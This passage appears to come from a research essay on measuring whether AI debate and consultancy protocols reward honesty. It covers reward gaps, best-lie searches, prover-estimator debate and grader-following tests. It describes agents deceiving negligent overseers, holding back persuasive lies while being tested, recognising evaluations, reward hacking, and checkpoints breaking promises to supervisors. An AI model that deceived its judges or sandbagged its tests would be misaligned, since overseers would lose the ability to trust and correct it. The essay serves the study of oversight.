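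Repeated paired runs can fail because the agent may stop following the instruction to defend a false answer. Kenton's agents learned to ignore such an instruction, though they had received it throughout training. If the runs do give an accurate warning, returning to an earlier checkpoint may work better than adding a penalty, which can teach the agent to misbehave in ways that the overseer misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, note that a monitor that works early in training can later fail to detect misbehavior for this reason. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In small models, this could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed.

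### What proofs about debate promise

Theorists address the changing gap differently, by trying to design a game in which honesty wins when both players play as well as they can, so that skill at lying doesn't help. They aim to prove results about equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues proved in their original proposal that, under optimal play, debate lets a judge with limited computing power settle a much larger class of problems than she could alone.

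Optimal play may require far more computation than any real debater has. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into a hundred plausible steps and hide the error where neither side can find it. The honest debater then knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell the judge which step is faulty. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to address this problem.

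One player, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each of them a probability of being true. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities, and the debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something the judge can check. The estimator doesn't have to locate the error. If one of a hundred steps is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each step a probability of 0.99. The prover can't profitably dispute any single estimate without knowing where the error is. But if the steps are treated as independent, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the false claim is not accepted.

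The same treatment could defeat a long honest argument, so the proof assumes that true claims have stable arguments, whose conclusions still hold when there are small doubts about individual steps. Under this and other assumptions, honesty wins at equilibrium even if the two players have similar computing power, so the honest player doesn't need to be vastly more capable than the dishonest one. The proof does not show that training will reach the equilibrium. Theorems about debate also often prove only that honesty is a winning strategy, so other strategies may do equally well.

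In the feedback-loop example, training can settle at either full honesty or full dishonesty. An agent that has practised only lying may earn less whenever it tries something else, so it could stay dishonest even if a proof shows that honesty is the best strategy for a perfectly skilled player. The result also depends on the judge making only the kinds of errors that the proof allows for. The long critiques that won the preliminary debates in mathematics exploited a bias in the judge.

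The 2025 safety case based on debate, by Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The case rests on four separate claims: training has made the agent good at the debate game, being good at the game implies being mostly honest, the agent will not become much less honest during use, and its work can tolerate some errors. An equilibrium proof supports the second claim. The first depends on training and requires some guarantee that the agent explores enough to find the winning strategies. For the third, the safety case proposes continuing to train the agent during use, so the starting point and course of training still matter after deployment.

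The mathematics experiment gives mixed evidence on whether training leads to honest play. After about 40% of training, the solver and critic had roughly stopped gaining on each other and showed no clear sign of cycling between strategies. But the solver was still less accurate than one trained on the true answers, and the critic still attacked correct solutions. A developer therefore can't tell from stable win rates alone which equilibrium the players have reached.

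### Which behaviours spread

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. This mathematical framework describes the pressures that make some of a model's traits more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers aim to replace qualitative arguments about how training changes a model with quantities that can be measured and compared.

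One prediction is that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training tasks should favour strategies that work in many settings, such as working out what will earn reward and doing that. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking reasoning that is rarer at the start can still dominate by the end if the set of tasks is sufficiently more diverse. A low starting share is therefore less reassuring than the feedback-loop example suggests, because a general strategy earns reward on every kind of task, while competing strategies earn it on only a few.

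When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, an agent rewarded for true answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. An agent rewarded by the judge earned more similar rewards on practised and new problems. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, an agent could learn from a few questions with a negative gap a way of persuading the judge that also earns reward on questions where the gap had been positive. An experimenter could check for this by training an agent only on questions with negative gaps, then repeating the paired runs on the others.

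## Agents that do not argue as assigned

A paired run measures the reward an agent gets when an experimenter tells it to lie. The agent might get more or less by lying on its own initiative. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this a key limitation of their benchmark, which compares simulated honesty with simulated dishonesty. Their results depend on current models simulating both reasonably well when told to. Earlier debate experiments rely on the same assumption.

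The benchmark's prompts instruct debaters to put equal effort into both sides. They include a warning that anything less than the debaters' best arguments would invalidate the experiment, and a suggestion to look for a reading of the question that would make the assigned answer right. But the benchmark has no check for whether the agent complied. If a model argues half-heartedly for false answers, perhaps because its developers trained it to be honest, the judge accepts those answers less often and the reward gap looks larger.

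### Arguing against one's own beliefs

In October 2025, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tested whether models argue better for positions they hold. The researchers asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) roughly 300 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. One was whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military would probably use for mass destruction. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers treated its most common answer as its belief. They reworded the questions and discarded those that any model answered inconsistently, leaving 145.

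The models debated each other on these questions, with three turns of about 200 words per debater, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners. Each model received one Elo rating for defending its own view and another for arguing against it. All four had a higher rating when defending their own view, and consultants also won more often when they agreed with the position they argued. In debates where the speakers took turns, the difference was fairly small for o3 and Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 when both defended their own views, but its overall rating was far below o3's because it did worse when arguing against its views.

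On factual questions, a capable agent usually believes the true answer. If it argues better for what it believes, part of the measured reward gap comes from this difference in argument quality. The gap would shrink if the agent learned to defend falsehoods equally well.

The judge's own opinions could also explain the result. When debaters spoke simultaneously, the judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time on average, regardless of who defended it. If the judge shared the debaters' opinions, debaters would win more often when defending their own views, even if they argued both sides equally well. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing debaters who defend the same side of the same question but disagree about whether that side is right.

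A further test found little sign of weak effort. GPT-5-chat compared two arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own view and one against it. It tended to rate the argument against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). Models also attacked their opponents slightly more when arguing against their own views.

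The researchers suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to language models. Only the judge's verdict affects the reward gap, so an argument that another model rates as better written can still receive a lower reward.

### The best available lie

Even an agent that tries equally hard on both sides may miss the most persuasive lie. Suppose honesty earns 0.70 and the lie the agent tells when prompted earns 0.50, so the measured gap is +0.20. If another lie would earn 0.75, the true incentive is 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05, and an agent that discovers this lie in training will earn more by telling it than by being honest. The agents that Kenton and colleagues instructed to answer wrongly argued clumsily at first, so the rewards for their first attempts would have understated what lying could earn.

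The repair is to compare honesty with the best dishonest strategy that anyone can find:

best-lie gap = reward for honesty − highest reward for a dishonest strategy

Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for auctions and votes, uses a similar quantity. In an auction, each bidder knows privately what an item is worth to her and may gain by bidding something else. The most she could gain is called her regret. Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, define it as

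regret = highest profit from any bid − profit from a truthful bid

with the other bids held fixed. A bidder can always choose the truthful bid, so regret is never negative. In the example above, honesty has a regret of 0.05. If the best lie earned only 0.60, the regret would be zero and the best-lie gap would be +0.10. The gap therefore also shows how much better a lie would have to become before it paid.

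A bidder in an auction has only one truthful bid, but an agent can defend a true answer well or badly. An experimenter who tries a hundred arguments for the false answer and only one for the true answer may conclude that lying earns more, when the agent only needs a better honest argument. If the best honest argument in the example earned 0.80, the incentive would be +0.05 in favour of honesty. To predict the effect of training that improves both kinds of argument, the experimenter should search equally hard on both sides. Searching only for lies shows whether an agent that is honest in its usual way could gain by lying.

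### What a search can miss

*Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) shows how to estimate the most that a participant could gain by misreporting. A mechanism is γ-incentive compatible if nobody can gain more than γ this way. The method calculates the average gain from each of a finite set of misreports, using a sample of the other participants' behaviour, and takes the largest average.

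One of their examples shows how this can fail. In a sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. A bidder who values the item at 1 earns nothing by honestly bidding 1. Her rival is equally likely to bid 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. If she bids just above 0.4, she wins half the time with a profit of almost 0.6, so she averages almost 0.30. No other bid does better. A researcher who tries only bids of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 will find a maximum average profit of 0.25, which is fairly close to 0.30.

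In another version, all four of the rival's possible bids are between 0.775 and 0.85. A bid just above 0.85 always wins and earns almost 0.15, but the same search finds no gain from lying because a bid of 0.75 always loses and a bid of 1 earns nothing.

Balcan and colleagues prove that a sufficiently fine grid gives a reliable estimate if the points where profits jump are spread out enough, and that the error shrinks as the number of samples grows. They also describe a way to choose misreports without a grid, although it can be hard to carry out. Both methods depend on the auction's mathematical structure, which specifies every possible report and what it earns.

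Nobody has a complete description of the arguments a language model could write in debate or consultancy and how a judge would respond to them. The reward for the best lie found by a search is therefore only a lower bound on the reward a lie could get. If the search finds a lie that gets a higher reward than the best honest argument, the protocol rewards lying on that question, but such a lie may exist even if the search doesn't find one.

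Curry and colleagues measured how much of the possible gain from misreporting a search can miss. They trained neural networks to run small auctions and looked for profitable misreports by gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts a bid in the direction that increases profit. The networks were simple enough for the researchers to calculate the maximum gain exactly as well. Even with 1,000 adjustments, the search found only 53% to 84% of that maximum. For one network that sold two items to two bidders, it found an average gain of 0.006, when the true figure was 0.011. The largest auctions they tried had three bidders and three items, so the exact calculation is still far from workable for a language-model judge.

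A noisy judge can cause the opposite error and make lying look more rewarding than it is, just as noise can make the lowest gap in a sample look negative. If 20 different lies each have an expected score of 0.50 and single verdicts vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the 20 scores will average about 0.69, which is close to the reward for honesty. As before, the remedy is to repeat the measurement for the highest-scoring lie and use only the new scores.

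### Searching with samples and with training

Arcadia Alignment developed a way to strengthen both sides of a debate without training them. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker Qwen model then judged each exchange. To simulate optimisation, they gave more weight to solutions and rebuttals that helped the solver win and to critiques that helped the critic. Choosing the best of n random draws from a pool of N gives the item ranked r, where N is the best rank, a probability of

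(r ÷ N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) ÷ N)ⁿ

From a pool of 50, the top solution is chosen 2% of the time with one draw and 18% with ten. Researchers can use the formula to vary the pressure on each player separately without generating new text.

On a set of programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone increased the solver's win rate but made its solutions less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on the programming problems and on visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. Choosing better critiques had no clear benefit beyond that of adding a critic. The main results come from only 28 questions, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed.

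This kind of search finds whatever convinces the judge, which may include mistakes. One program was supposed to calculate how many random steps it takes on average to visit every point of a branching network. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right after a weak critique and a 0% chance after a stronger one. According to the stronger critique, the program gave 6 in a simple case where the correct answer was 4. The program was wrong, but the correct answer is 5.

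Arcadia Alignment's method could be used to estimate a best-lie gap, although Arcadia did not assign true and false positions. An experimenter could sample many arguments for each assigned answer, score each argument after the opponent's strongest reply, and compare the best argument for the true answer with the best one for the false answer. This would be expensive, since the full set of solutions, critiques and rebuttals cost about $500 per question. Sampling would also understate what training could find because, as the researchers note, reinforcement learning can optimise much further than choosing from samples and can teach an agent a trick that works on many questions.

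*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a search that does use training, in which a small Llama 2 model learned to play a version of the word game Codenames. The model gives a clue, and a fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue until it hits a forbidden word. The true score is the number of good words guessed before then. One simulated overseer was negligent and checked only two of the four forbidden words. In some runs, the model earned extra reward for scoring higher with the flawed overseer than with a flawless one, which gave it a direct incentive to deceive.

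| How the negligent overseer evaluated the clue | Incentive to deceive | True score | Overseer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By itself | No | 2.78 | 4.22 |
| By itself | Yes | 1.73 | 4.00 |
| With the model's list of target words (consultancy) | No | 2.70 | 2.10 |
| With the model's list of target words (consultancy) | Yes | 2.35 | 2.04 |
| With objections from a trained critic | No | 2.95 | 0.78 |
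| With objections from a trained critic | Yes | 2.87 | 0.80 |

The overseer's scores are comparable only within a protocol, because the first protocol counts words differently from the other two. When the overseer worked alone, the incentive reduced the true score by 1.05 points but the overseer's score by only 0.22. The model could therefore have given much worse clues for almost the same reward, but it did not go that far without the incentive. The critic made deception much harder because it could point out the forbidden words that the overseer had skipped.

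Training missed some strategies too. In the consultancy version, the researchers replaced the model with a program that sampled many clues and chose the one with the highest reward. With the same incentive to deceive, its clues had a true score of 1.09 and an overseer's score of 3.83. The program deceived the overseer more than the trained model did and earned a higher score, possibly by exploiting noise in the guesser. Someone who had tested consultancy only by training the model would have overestimated how safe it was.

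### Agents that know they are being measured

A strategic agent might hold back its best lies on purpose. To get developers to adopt a protocol it could exploit, it could give the 0.50 lie during the test and save the 0.75 lie for later. The measured gap would again be +0.20. Sampling more of its arguments would not help if it held back every time. An experimenter could have other models write arguments for the false answer and check whether the judge finds them more convincing than the agent's own.

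The benchmark's prompts tell debaters that they are helping to evaluate language models' reasoning, and tell consultants that they are part of an experiment on AI debate. Even agents that could not have recognised the test on their own could therefore behave differently during it.

Training is a more demanding test, because an agent that holds back its most persuasive arguments loses reward. But a strategic agent may accept the loss. An agent that gives an honest answer once in a million attempts has a 77% chance of giving none in 256,000 responses, so even a much higher reward for honesty would probably not make it more honest. An agent that refuses to lie in training will look honest even under a protocol that rewards lying, and could start lying afterwards. Roger's argument for letting the agent choose its side has the same weakness, because the difference in reward can affect the agent's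 choice only if it tries both sides.

There is evidence that models can recognise tests of this kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes cases where a prompt told a model that its grader and its users wanted different things. One model sided with the users because it thought graders would reward that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the users wanted. The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, so the examples do not show how often this happens.

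### Testing whether an agent follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues devised the Apollo Research and OpenAI test that vigji repeated on Olmo 3. The test avoids this problem by changing what a model believes instead of changing its prompt. The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,000 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and compared their choices.

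The grader's and the leadership's preferences had to conflict. In early experiments, the researchers gave the model only one party's preference, and it sometimes inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to please its users. When the documents describe opposite preferences, the model has to choose between them.

The size of the effect is the difference in log odds between the two copies:

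effect = log odds of the behaviour when the grader favours it − log odds when the grader opposes it

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers think its training had not fully overcome the original model's habits.

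They then tested four checkpoints from a run in which OpenAI trained its o3 model for capability, without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more closely. The increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others.

The researchers also tested a situation in which the model could not both be honest and complete its task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete the task.

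| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Effect in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed its rate little, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed it a lot. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. A test in which the model could falsify a report gave similar results.

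A paired run changes the agent's position and measures its reward, while the test by Højmark and colleagues changes what the agent believes about the reward and measures its behaviour. Using both would show how much a protocol rewards honesty and how strongly the agent responds to what it thinks will be rewarded. An agent like the late checkpoint might start lying without further training if it learned that a judge preferred false answers. An agent that ignores its grader could still become dishonest through training, since reinforcement learning strengthens rewarded answers whether or not the agent thinks about rewards.

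The test can't show why an agent follows its grader. The agent may value approval for its own sake, or it may want to avoid being changed so that it can pursue some other goal later. Both kinds of agent behave alike as long as they think someone is grading them. The researchers also limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, which were mostly coding, though they think the results on falsified reports may point to a more general change.

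### True positions and honest ones

An agent can argue dishonestly for a true answer. Suppose it misreads the problem about the baker and believes that she sold 45 loaves. If the experimenter assigns it the correct answer, 35, it has to defend something it thinks is false, but it can argue sincerely for 45. The reward gap counts the argument for 35 as honest and the argument for 45 as dishonest.

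Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, keep the two ideas apart. An agent is honest if it accurately reports its beliefs, while truthfulness depends on whether what it says is true. The reward gap measures the reward for truth. If the gap is g on every question, whatever the agent believes, and the agent believes the true answer on a share k of questions, then

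average reward for honesty over dishonesty = k × g − (1 − k) × g = (2k − 1) × g

With a gap of 0.2, an agent that is right about 90% of questions earns 0.16 more on average by saying what it believes than by arguing the opposite. An agent that is right about only 40% earns 0.04 less. A judge who favours the truth therefore rewards an agent for arguing against its beliefs on questions it usually gets wrong. Training might correct those beliefs or teach the agent to say things it doesn't believe, and the rewards would be the same in both cases.

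Before a paired run, experimenters could ask the agent for its answer several times in different words, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* did. They could then report the gap separately for questions on which the agent believed the true answer and those on which it believed the false one. That paper describes its way of measuring beliefs as relatively weak, and a strategic agent could also misreport its beliefs.

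Better feedback does not fully solve this problem. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that answers questions about weather reports. Its developers can check what it says about temperature, rainfall and wind, but they also want to know whether the sun was shining, which the reports do not record. One possible agent gives its own best estimate, while another predicts which answer an evaluator would consider true. As long as evaluators are right, both agents give the same answers and earn the same rewards.

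The researchers prove that no training method based only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. This holds even for a judge who accepts every true answer and rejects every false one during training, which gives the largest possible reward gap for acceptance. If that judge is later wrong about something the agent knows, an honest agent will tell her what it believes, but an agent that has learned to match her beliefs will repeat her mistake. The theorem does not give the probability of each outcome, and it does not cover methods that examine the model's internals.
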